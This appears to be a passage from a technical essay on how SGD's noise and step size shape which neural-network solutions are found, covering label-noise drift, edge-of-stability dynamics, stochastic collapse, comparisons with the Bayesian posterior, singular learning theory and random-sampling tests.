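They also added the penalty to the loss explicitly and trained with a learning rate one-eighth of the best one. Test accuracy rose, and the penalty's best coefficient, 1/64, equalled the best learning rate for ordinary SGD. The best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy without the explicit penalty, but the two were the same with it. Much of the benefit of large steps in this network therefore seems to come from this penalty, which a developer could write down and minimise.

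### How label noise selects flat solutions

Plain SGD stops at a perfect fit, but the weights keep moving if the developer adds a fresh random error, here +σ or −σ, to each label at every step. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that, near such a fit, this noise acts like a penalty on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights.

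Suppose a valley of perfect fits runs along a coordinate s, and the loss at distance u from the valley floor is κ(s)u²/2. Label noise is stronger where the curvature κ is higher, so u has the same variance everywhere, ησ²/(2B). The slope along the valley is κ′(s)u²/2, which averages κ′(s) · ησ²/(4B). The weights therefore drift towards lower curvature, as if the loss contained the penalty

(ησ²/4B) · Tr A

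where Tr A is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a version of this for general smooth models. A run that starts close enough to a perfect fit comes near a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is almost zero, within a number of steps polynomial in the required accuracy. For large learning rates, they found a larger penalty than the simple formula gives. It is about 2.6 times as large when ηκ is 1.8, and it goes to infinity as ηκ approaches 2.

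This drift favours low curvature much more strongly than a Gibbs distribution does. A Gibbs sampler samples points along the valley with density proportional to 1/√κ, where κ is the curvature. In the network that turns 1 into 6, the curvature is 37 at weights (1, 6) and 13 at (2, 3), so a Gibbs sampler would favour the second point by a factor of only 1.7. Label noise moves the weights from either point to about (2.45, 2.45), where the curvature reaches its minimum of 12, and then keeps them fluctuating nearby.

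All those weights compute the same function, but the drift can also affect which function the model learns. Take a model that predicts a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with one training example, the input (1, 2) and the answer 2. Many pairs of products (a₁b₁, a₂b₂) fit this example, including (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 2). The total curvature is lowest at (2, 0), and descending the penalty leads there from almost any start, so different random starts give the same function, which ignores the second input. Huang and Deng describe similar results, in which label noise leads to sparse solutions, but warn that the preference depends on the model and isn't a universal drift to the flattest minimum. The preference also requires fresh label errors at every step, so corrupting the labels once before training doesn't produce it.

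### The stability limit

Large steps rule out some solutions even without noise. Gradient descent diverges from a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η, as the quadratic calculation for finite steps showed. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that full-batch gradient descent usually reaches this limit.

Cohen and colleagues tracked the highest curvature of the loss, or sharpness, while training many networks. It tended to rise as long as it was below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In an image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. In a smaller network with η = 0.01, it rose to the limit of 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the direction of highest curvature. After about 215 steps, the swings had grown large enough to make the loss jump.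 But training recovered, and the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they lowered the learning rate to raise the limit to 300, the sharpness climbed again until it reached the new limit.

Huang and Deng trace the recovery to cubic terms in the loss, which describe how the curvature changes from place to place. In the valley calculation, these terms cause swings of size u to create a slope of κ′(s)u²/2 along the valley, which pushes the weights towards lower curvature, just as label noise does. Here the swings come from overshooting rather than random noise. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and proves that, in a large region, training on it ends with a sharpness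 just below 2/η.

Cohen and colleagues compare the result to constrained optimisation because gradient descent lowers the loss while the step size keeps the sharpness from rising any further. This strictly limits which solutions are available, but it doesn't make the choice among them random. The limit is less clear-cut for SGD because minibatch training doesn't hold the sharpness at any fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches generally keep it lower.

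### Collapse to simpler networks

Noise can also remove parts of a network. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) studied sets of weight values that SGD can't leave once it enters them. For example, if all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, their gradients are zero on every minibatch (for most common types of unit), so the unit stays switched off. Two units in the same layer with identical weights also receive identical updates, so they stay identical.

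SGD can approach such a set even if the loss pushes it away. Near the set, the noise is proportional to the distance from it, so each step multiplies the distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, but one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.9, so after 100 steps a typical run is about 200 times closer. In continuous time, if the loss makes the distance grow at rate μ and the noise has strength ζ, the logarithm of the distance changes at an average rate of μ − ζ²/2, so the weights collapse onto the set when ζ² exceeds 2μ.

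Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the loss (θ² − μ)²/4, which has minima at √μ and −√μ and a local maximum at zero. With noise of strength ζθ, the stationary density for positive θ is proportional to

θ^(2μ/ζ² − 2) · exp(−θ²/ζ²)

(The paper gives a different exponent for θ, which doesn't match its own condition for collapse.) When μ = 1, the positive minimum is at θ = 1. The most likely value of θ is 0.87 at ζ = 0.5 and zero at ζ = 1. From ζ = √2 upwards, all the probability is at zero, the local maximum between the two minima.

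Two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, showed signs of collapse. After training, many units in the same layer had nearly identical weights, and higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct units. The effect of batch size was less regular, which doesn't fit well with a theory in which only the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) should matter.

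Collapse might explain why a long early phase with a high learning rate helps. In a simplified two-layer linear model, Chen and colleagues showed that the network learns a pattern in the data only if the pattern's strength exceeds a threshold proportional to the learning rate. Weaker patterns, which often appear in the training set only by chance, collapse to zero. In the image classifiers, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps, but continuing at the high rate for longer before lowering it gave better final accuracy and fewer distinct units. The experiment didn't test whether the loss of units caused the improvement.

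Collapse can concentrate probability on sets that random starting weights have zero probability of landing in, so the density ratio has no upper limit and collapse doesn't count as soft optimisation. It also isn't hard optimisation of the training loss, because it can happen at a point where the loss is high.

### Entropic forces

*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) describes the finite-step penalty in terms that make it sound like random sampling. It calls the penalty in the modified loss, the average of (η/4)|∇Lₖ|² over minibatches, an "effective entropy", and calls its slope an entropic force. In ordinary thermodynamics, a system at a fixed temperature T minimises its energy minus T times its entropy. It therefore tends towards higher entropy, which is why a Gibbs distribution spreads out. The effective entropy enters the modified loss with the opposite sign, so SGD lowers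 it.

Scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged but changes the gradients, so the penalty favours one particular scaling. The account therefore predicts that, without a penalty on large weights, the average squared gradient will become equal in every layer. In the network with weights a and b, this means that a and b become equal in size.

Ziyin and colleagues also prove that, at the global minimum of their modified loss and as the learning rate approaches zero, any two deep linear networks that learn the same task have hidden layers that are the same except for rotation and scale. This holds even if the networks have different depths and receive differently transformed inputs. In an experiment with two six-layer networks and transformed images of digits, the layers became aligned. Here the force makes the outcome less random by removing traces of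 the random starting weights.

The penalty doesn't always favour flat solutions. In a two-layer linear network, Ziyin and colleagues show that it does if the labels are equally noisy for every output. If there are two outputs and one has 1% of the other's noise variance, their formula gives a total curvature 2.3 times the lowest possible. In that case, SGD reduces its gradient noise by moving to a sharper minimum.

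*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) connects the penalty to entropy production, a more standard thermodynamic quantity that measures how much more likely a path is than its reverse. A gradient descent step followed by a gradient ascent step with the same η doesn't return exactly to the starting point. For the quadratic loss with ηλ = 0.2, the first step takes θ to 0.8θ and the second takes it to 0.96θ. The paper proves that the potential behind this discrepancy is (η/4)|∇L|² to leading order. The same expression comes from the finite-step calculation, from repeatedly splitting each step in two, and from entropy production.

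So the penalty reading and the entropy reading describe the same push, at least for small steps. Entropy production is a property of the path, so we can't infer from a low rate whether the final weights are spread out or concentrated. To define entropy production for gradient descent, Ziyin and colleagues had to add artificial noise and then take the limit as the noise vanishes.

They also warn against treating the learning rate as a temperature, because a higher learning rate can reduce fluctuations. They trained a small transformer to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, with 5% of the target symbols replaced at random. After 1,000 steps they raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of five. The higher rate made the updates fluctuate less, whereas in a simple linear model it made them fluctuate more. Their explanation is that the transformer could move to a region with less gradient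 noise, while the linear model had only one minimum.

### Training without minibatch noise

If the benefit of noise comes from a penalty, full-batch training with that penalty should do as well as SGD. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) by training a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They started with settings tuned for SGD and changed them one after another. From the third row on, each row of the table includes the changes above it.

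| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many passes, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

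Most of the accuracy gap between full-batch training and SGD closed before Geiping and colleagues added the penalty, so much of the original problem was unstable or incomplete training. They used the penalty that Smith and colleagues had derived, calculated over fixed blocks of images. Adding it to ordinary SGD made no significant difference, as one would expect if SGD already applies it implicitly. Adding only random noise to the full-batch gradient didn't close the gap. Accuracy was 61% with one kind of noise and 79% with another.

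These runs still flipped and cropped the images at random. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues fixed ten altered copies of each image before training. Full-batch training reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Without altered images, it reached 89.17%, against 90.07% for carefully tuned SGD. The full-batch runs had no randomness once the starting weights and data were fixed, so minibatch noise is unnecessary for good generalisation on this task. The starting weights were still random, though, so the experiment doesn't count against the posterior claim.

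More recent comparisons give mixed results. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) compared full-batch and minibatch training on coloured images of digits, where a network can use colour as a shortcut. Both fitted the training set perfectly, but test accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with batches of 128. The full-batch network's internal features separated the images by colour, while the minibatch network's separated them by digit. The paper attributes the difference to minibatch noise, but the deterministic penalty on disagreement between examples could have the same effect.

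In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026), a network trained with full batches on 256 examples of a binary task got every training bit right but only 74% of the test bits. Training with batches of 16 to 128 also fitted all the training data, and the paper concludes that full-batch updates don't explain how the network generalises. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) finds that batch size matters more with Adam. It proves for a simplified image model that Adam with very large batches behaves almost like full-batch Adam, fits the noise in the images and generalises poorly. Its conclusions for small batches are fundamentally different. These results don't contradict Geiping and colleagues, who had to change the training method considerably before full batches worked well.

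### Does flatness cause generalisation?

Several of these effects lead to flatter minima, and many researchers think flat minima generalise better. The intuition is that if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, the solution doesn't depend on fine details of the training set. Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates led to flatter solutions with lower test error. In Geiping and colleagues' full-batch experiments, the loss was also flatter around the networks that succeeded than around those that failed.

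Huang and Deng describe a more formal argument based on PAC-Bayes bounds, which are generalisation bounds for a distribution Q over weights that weaken as Q's KL divergence from a base distribution grows. Around a flat minimum, Q can be wide and still have a low loss. Around a sharp minimum, Q has to be narrow in the steep directions to keep the loss low. If Q is a bell curve already much narrower than the base distribution, making it ten times narrower adds about 2.3 to the KL divergence for each direction, so a sharp minimum with thousands of steep directions has a much weaker guarantee.

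The main objection, which also came up with the two basins, is that curvature depends on how the weights are scaled. The weights (1, 6) and (2, 3) generalise identically, although one has almost three times the curvature of the other, so curvature alone can't determine how well a network generalises. Huang and Deng suggest replacing curvature with local entropy, which measures how many low-loss solutions surround a point. But local entropy also changes with the scale of the weights unless the base distribution changes too. The probability that random weights compute a given function doesn't have this problem, because it includes every setting of the weights that computes the function, whether sharp or flat.

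Other evidence suggests that flatness is at most part of the explanation. Cohen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sharpness affects generalisation. Under unequal label noise, the penalty that Ziyin and colleagues study favours sharper minima. The experiments with explicit penalties test an intervention rather than just a correlation, but they penalise gradients, which changes more than the curvature. The evidence supports treating flatness as a useful sign of generalisation in many ordinary networks, but not as its general cause.

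### Random choice or a different target

By the definition of soft optimisation, the finite-step penalty and the entropic force are hard optimisation of a changed loss, and the stability limit is a hard constraint. Label-noise drift is hard optimisation of flatness among perfect fits to the training data, with a small random fluctuation around the result. In each case, the noise or the step size determines the target that training moves towards.

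A run's outcome can still be random because its starting weights are random, and how much of that randomness remains depends on the model. In the introduction's example, where w₁ + w₂ must equal 2, the curvature is the same at every perfect fit, so none of the penalties reduces the initial spread of w₁ − w₂. In the model with two products, label noise leads almost every run to the same function. The density ratio can then grow without limit as the fluctuations shrink, even though every step contains fresh noise.

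## SGD from random starts compared with the Bayesian posterior

According to the posterior claim, SGD from random starts finds each function about as often as that function appears among random networks that fit the training data. The claim can explain generalisation in trained networks only if most of those random networks generalise too, so part of the evidence comes from untrained networks.

### Why random weights favour simple functions

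For example, a single unit might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of its inputs. If w₁, w₂ and b are drawn from a standard normal distribution, 55% of draws give a constant function, which has the same output for every input. Only 1.5% give AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Many draws give a constant function, including every draw in which w₁, w₂ and b have the same sign, whereas AND requires w₁ and w₂ to be positive and −b to lie between the larger of them and their sum.

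Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the same effect in a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The network has 128 possible inputs and can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions on them. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. The probability of a function was close to 1/(89r), where r is its rank from most to least common, which gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten their lists of 128 outputs.

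Algorithmic information theory offers a reason. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the function f. Anyone who knows the network's design and the distribution of its weights can give each function f a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f. A function with a probability of one in 1,000 then needs about ten bits, plus a fixed number to describe the network. So K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant, and therefore

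P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant)

The bound implies that complex functions must be rare. Nobody can compute a function's Kolmogorov complexity K exactly, so Valle Pérez and colleagues use an approximation and a looser form of the bound. However, the bound only sets an upper limit on each function's probability. A network that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it, so the evidence that simple functions are common comes from experiments.

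Simplicity bias also has to offset the number of functions with complexity K, which grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that the bias and this growth nearly cancel in ordinary networks. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the functions of complexity 20 are together as probable as those of complexity 100. With a slightly weaker bias of 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 would together be 256 times as probable.

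They tested this by varying the bias towards simple functions, which is weaker in tanh networks when the initial weights are more spread out. They trained ten-layer networks from 1,000 random initialisations on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with an initial spread of 8 generalised much worse than those with a spread of 1. When it was very complex, both did badly. Even at a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But there were so many complex functions that random weights still mostly produced those, and training with SGD did not change this.

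The same researchers predicted the complexity of the functions that SGD would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for ε = 10% and n = 64. They multiplied this by the probability that random weights give a function of that complexity, then rescaled the result to get an approximate posterior. This posterior captured the main trends in SGD's results for both spreads of initial weights. On the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10, a wider spread also made generalisation worse.

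This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the base distribution and the trained networks changed with it. But a wider spread also moves the points where SGD starts, so this experiment doesn't show whether SGD favours simple functions because they fill more of the space or because it starts near one and doesn't go far.

If SGD does sample the posterior, simplicity bias leads to a guarantee about generalisation. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples the weights with zero training error close to uniformly. A PAC-Bayes bound then says that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

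−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

where ε is now the average error on new inputs, and P(S) is the fraction of random networks that fit the training set S. Suppose there are 10,000 examples with two possible labels, and δ is 0.05. If random networks gave every possible labelling equally often, P(S) would be 2^(−10,000) and the bound would be 50%, no better than tossing a coin. If P(S) were 10^(−400), the bound would be 9%. So P(S) can be absurdly small and still large enough to imply good generalisation. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers' bounds were fairly tight and followed the real errors. They cover SGD only to the extent that SGD resembles the posterior.

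### A million runs against a million draws

To compare the two directly, Mingard and colleagues estimated two probabilities for each function f that fits the training set:

- P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S), the posterior probability of f.
- P_SGD(f|S), the share of SGD runs from random starting weights that compute f when they first reach zero training error.

A function's posterior probability depends on how much of parameter space produces that function, while its probability under SGD depends on how many of the random starting points lead to it. Functions that fill more of parameter space are often reached from more starting points, but the two quantities don't have to be proportional.

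Two trained networks almost never agree on every possible image, so the researchers counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of 100 test images. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images, labelled odd or even. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label the test images, and a network this large could probably produce any of them while still fitting the training set.

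They trained the network a million times with SGD and also took a million samples from an estimate of the posterior. Drawing random weights until they happened to fit 10,000 images would have taken far too long, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of images approach a joint normal distribution, which researchers can calculate from the images. They can then use a standard formula to condition this distribution on the training labels.

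The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases. The two estimates for a function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average probability of a labelling is about 10^(−30). SGD's networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the posterior's got 1.61% wrong.

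The 913 matches aren't independent pieces of evidence. Mingard and colleagues found that a few hard images caused most of the errors, and that errors on different images were almost independent. If ten images were hard and every network got the other 90 right, there would be 1,024 possible labellings, but ten error rates would determine all their probabilities. The experiment therefore mainly shows that SGD and the posterior get the same images wrong at similar rates. This is still a substantial result, because a different method of choosing among perfect fits could have made quite different mistakes.

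### Why the two might agree, and where they don't

Mingard and colleagues think the match can hold without SGD reaching equilibrium, because the volumes of weight space belonging to different functions vary by many orders of magnitude. If one function has 10²⁰ times the volume of another, SGD could be biased towards the one with less volume by a factor of 1,000 and still almost never find it. They compare this with evolution, where a population tends to reach common structures first simply because many gene sequences produce them. Both simulated and natural RNA molecules show this pattern.

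The explanation predicts a weaker match when the volumes are more equal, and the results fit this prediction. The table covers four experiments with squared-error loss. Its middle columns give the share of each method's probability that falls on functions both methods found.

| Task and optimiser | Optimiser's share | Posterior's share | Mean test error (optimiser / posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|
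| MNIST, SGD | 97.7% | 99.96% | 1.88% / 1.61% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 77.0% | 54.1% | 5.22% / 5.04% |
| Radar signals, Adam | 99.8% | 43.1% | 4.59% / 5.41% |
| MNIST with 20% of training labels randomised, SGD | 24.3% | 99.3% | 13.4% / 5.8% |

The film-review result used only 2,200 training runs, so many functions could be missing by chance. The mismatch in the last row, where some labels were random, is harder to explain that way. SGD still found nearly all the functions most probable under the posterior, but three quarters of its runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample, and its error rate was more than twice that of the sample. The match was also weaker with less training data. With 1,000 images, only about 40% of runs with Adagrad, a variant of SGD, ended at functions in the posterior sample.

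Even on clean data, the choice of optimiser affects test error. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with four variants of SGD, each with a batch size of 128 and cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. The mean test error was 1.02% with RMSprop, 1.23% with Adadelta, 2.20% with Adam and 2.63% with Adagrad. The posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it can't explain these differences.

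Batch size had a similar effect. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at a batch size of 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, about the same as at 128, and the most common functions had similar probabilities again. So the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which sets the temperature in the Gibbs claim, affects which functions training finds. With squared-error loss, however, larger batches generalised better, so a theory based only on the amount of noise can't explain both results.

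Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, which is fair in explaining why networks do far better than chance, but for a developer, halving the error rate is a large effect. The 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues also accepts that SGD can add useful biases. It suggests that SGD helps networks learn useful internal features, and that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from the optimiser's biases.

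### How far the comparison can be trusted

The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, so as a check, Mingard and colleagues returned to the small, finite network with seven binary inputs. They drew its weights ten billion times and kept the draws that fitted 32 chosen inputs, which samples the posterior directly. The resulting probabilities correlated with SGD's and were of similar size. With cross-entropy loss, the most likely functions were about twice as probable under SGD as in the posterior.

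This check also does not rely on the small test set, because it compares functions on all 128 inputs. But it works only for targets simple enough that random weights sometimes fit the training examples. It also showed that the approximation the researchers used for cross-entropy loss on larger tasks can greatly underestimate the probabilities of complex functions. To correct for this, they multiplied the estimated posterior by 3.59 for MNIST and by 115,000 for film reviews. The cross-entropy results are therefore better evidence of the functions' relative probabilities than of their absolute probabilities.

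A test set much larger than 100 images would be impractical, because each complete labelling becomes much rarer as the set grows. Doubling the set's size roughly squares the number of samples needed. A second set of 100 images gave similar results, and the errors were nearly independent, which suggests that a larger set would also give similar results. But two networks that agree on 100 ordinary digits could still behave differently on unusual inputs. All the tasks had just two classes, and although the argument about volumes should also apply to more, these experiments don't test that.

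Most of the runs stopped as soon as they reached zero training error, but developers often train for longer. Training for 64 more passes through the data reduced Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.73%, and with cross-entropy loss it generally brought the function probabilities closer to the posterior. The match therefore doesn't seem to be an artefact of early stopping.

Rare functions are a more serious gap in the evidence. A million runs will probably miss any function with a probability well below one in a million. If SGD finds some function once in 100 million runs and its posterior probability is 10^(−16), neither sample is likely to contain it, although SGD makes it 100 million times as probable. Mingard and colleagues could estimate such tiny probabilities for the posterior but not for SGD. They only conjecture that SGD's probabilities fall in the same way for functions with many errors.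 Good average agreement therefore does not limit the density ratio of a rare, harmful function.

The posterior also depends on the distribution of the initial weights. In the earlier two-weight model, training matched the posterior only when both weights had the same initial spread. Changing the initial distribution had a large effect on which functions random weights produced in tanh networks, but little effect in ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged. The claim that training matches the posterior therefore applies to a particular network with a particular initialisation, and evidence for one combination may not carry over to another.

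The neural tangent kernel describes the outcome of gradient descent in the limit of infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. On the MNIST task, ten million samples drawn with this method missed functions that held 34% of SGD's probability and 22.5% of the posterior's. SGD was therefore closer to the posterior than this idealised gradient descent was, and Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitely small steps explain the difference.

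### Sampling the posterior of finite networks

Other researchers have sampled the posterior of realistic finite networks. They mostly use the smoother posterior that Welling and Teh sampled, which makes badly fitting weights unlikely instead of excluding them. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues averaged predictions over samples from this posterior and got worse results than with ordinary SGD. Predictions improved when they sharpened the posterior by raising its density to a power 1/T with T below 1. Researchers call this improvement the cold posterior effect. Mingard and colleagues note that this work found larger differences from SGD than earlier comparisons based on Gaussian processes did.

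One explanation is dataset curation. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if s people independently agree on its label. If a model gives that label probability p, the chance that all s people choose it is pˢ. The standard posterior counts the label as one observation, so it underweights the data by a factor of s, and a colder posterior corrects for this. Another possible cause is a prior that describes sensible networks poorly.

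In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) traced most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that is accurate but requires an enormous amount of computation for networks of this size. Without augmentation, they found little need for a cold posterior. Averaging over the samples beat standard training on ordinary test images but did worse on corrupted ones. Sets of separately trained SGD networks made noticeably different predictions from the sampled posterior, though they were about as close to it as a standard form of Langevin sampling.

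These results don't directly contradict the match on MNIST. Mingard and colleagues condition on zero training errors, which they describe as similar to using a low temperature. Their likelihood is 1 for a function that fits the training data and 0 for any other. Raising either value to a positive power changes nothing, so cooling the likelihood would leave the posterior unchanged. The studies of finite networks also average many samples, whereas the claimed match is between one trained network and one posterior draw. The results do suggest that the match could fail on inputs unlike the training data, which the MNIST experiments didn't examine.

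### Singular learning theory

The curvature formula from the two-basin example, which Smith and Le also use, estimates how the smoother posterior divides its probability between regions of weight space that fit the data about equally well. The formula fails when the loss is flat in some directions. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers that case by measuring how quickly the volume of weights with loss below a threshold shrinks as the threshold falls.

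Let v(ε) be the prior probability of the weights in a region whose loss is within ε of the region's minimum. For small ε, v(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here λ is the learning coefficient, not the curvature it stood for earlier. It is d/2 in a bowl that curves upwards in all d directions and smaller in flatter regions, so it acts as an effective count of parameters.

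Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this with the loss a²b², which is zero along both axes. On the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, this loss is below 0.0001 over 5.6% of the area, compared with 0.008% for the ordinary bowl a² + b². Both losses have two weights, but λ is 1/2 for the first and 1 for the second.

With n training examples, the posterior weights each setting of the weights by exp(−nL), where L is the average loss. Only weights within about 1/n of the region's minimum loss contribute much, and their prior probability is about n^(−λ). The mass of the whole region is therefore about exp(−nL) · n^(−λ), where L is now its minimum loss. Minus the logarithm of this mass is the region's free energy,

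F ≈ nL + λ log n

up to smaller terms. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability.

Suppose one region has L = 0.10 and λ = 50, while another has L = 0.11 and λ = 5. The first fits the data better and the second is simpler.

| Training examples n | Free energy with L = 0.10, λ = 50 | Free energy with L = 0.11, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 445 | 145 |
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 11,058 |

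With 1,000 examples, the simpler region is more probable by a factor of about e³⁰⁰. With 100,000 examples, the region with the better fit is more probable by an even larger factor. The two are equally probable at about 49,000 examples. Over a span of about 1,100 examples around that point, the odds go from 150 to 1 in favour of the simpler region to 150 to 1 against it. Researchers call such an abrupt switch a phase transition.

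The same formula applies to a Gibbs distribution at temperature T if we replace n with 1/T. If SGD sampled such a distribution, lowering T from 0.001 to 0.00001 would cause the same switch without any new data.

When several regions contain perfect solutions, the posterior favours the one with the smallest λ more strongly as the number of training examples, n, grows. At 50,000 examples, a region whose λ is lower by 1 has about 50,000 times the mass. Under the theory's assumptions, the average prediction error is about λ/n, so the favoured region also generalises best. Levine cautions that the theory doesn't guarantee that the favoured solution does what its developers intended. A shortcut that works on the training data could have a smaller λ than the intended solution.

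### Does SGD follow the free energy?

Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, and Levine calls its link to gradient descent a central open question. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to the stages of SGD training is a conjecture. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) goes further, describing a network in training as constantly trying to minimise free energy. The evidence doesn't yet support that claim for SGD in general.

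Researchers can estimate λ near the weights that SGD has reached by adding noise and measuring how much the loss rises. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model. According to Levine, the estimated λ jumps at particular moments in training as new internal structure forms, although most of this work uses fairly small networks and its validation is preliminary. These measurements don't establish that SGD reached those weights because the free energy was low.

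Training without noise could easily behave differently from the posterior. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that the result depends on whether the noise goes to zero before or after training time goes to infinity. If the noise goes to zero first, a run can get stuck permanently at a point that depends on where it started, but if the run first has unlimited time to reach equilibrium and the noise then goes to zero, the starting point has no effect. The posterior corresponds to the second case, while real training has limited noise and time.

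The theoretical support is strongest for SGD with added noise. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied weights that move among perfect fits under weak noise of equal strength in every direction. The results suggest that the weights drift towards regions with a smaller λ, or with the same λ and a larger logarithmic factor. The loss a²b² shows why when the weights are on the axis b = 0, at a distance a from the crossing point. Noise makes b fluctuate more where a is small, because the valley is wider there. Multiplied by the strength of the pull towards low loss, a²b² averages 1/2 wherever the weights are on the axis. The average force on a is therefore −1/a, which grows without limit as the weights approach the crossing point. In the limit that Larsson derives heuristically, the weights reach that point and stay there.

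Larsson doesn't prove that the noisy process converges to this limit. The analysis requires a loss without kinks, which excludes ReLU networks, and it doesn't cover noise that varies with direction. That leaves a large gap for plain SGD, whose noise disappears when the network fits every example. At a perfect fit, nothing makes b fluctuate, and the weights don't drift towards smaller λ.

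## Tests that replace SGD with random sampling

If the posterior claim is right, drawing random weights until one set fits the training data should give networks that generalise about as well as those trained with SGD. Mingard and colleagues had to approximate their networks as infinitely wide to test this on thousands of images. Other researchers have sampled finite networks directly or counted them.

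Most of this work tests the volume hypothesis, the claim that most of the weights that fit the training data, measured by volume, also generalise well. If so, almost any method that fits the data will probably find weights that generalise well. In an early study, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) trained an image classifier with 11 gradient-based methods and two others. The resulting classifiers all generalised far better than a linear model, which suggested that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice of optimiser.

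### Guess and Check

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the volume hypothesis and tested it with a method called Guess and Check. The method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, checks whether the network classifies all the training examples correctly, and starts again if it doesn't. It uses no gradients, so how strongly it favours a function depends only on the share of weight settings that compute it.

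The result is an exact draw from the posterior with a uniform base distribution. It is therefore also a draw from a quantilizer with q = P(S), where P(S) is the fraction of random networks that fit the data. Finding one such network takes 1/P(S) guesses on average. If random networks classified each of 32 two-class examples correctly half the time, independently of the others, the average would be about four billion guesses.

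Chiang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A network of this size can fit all the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. But the randomly sampled networks did much better than linear models, and their reported test accuracy was comparable to SGD's.

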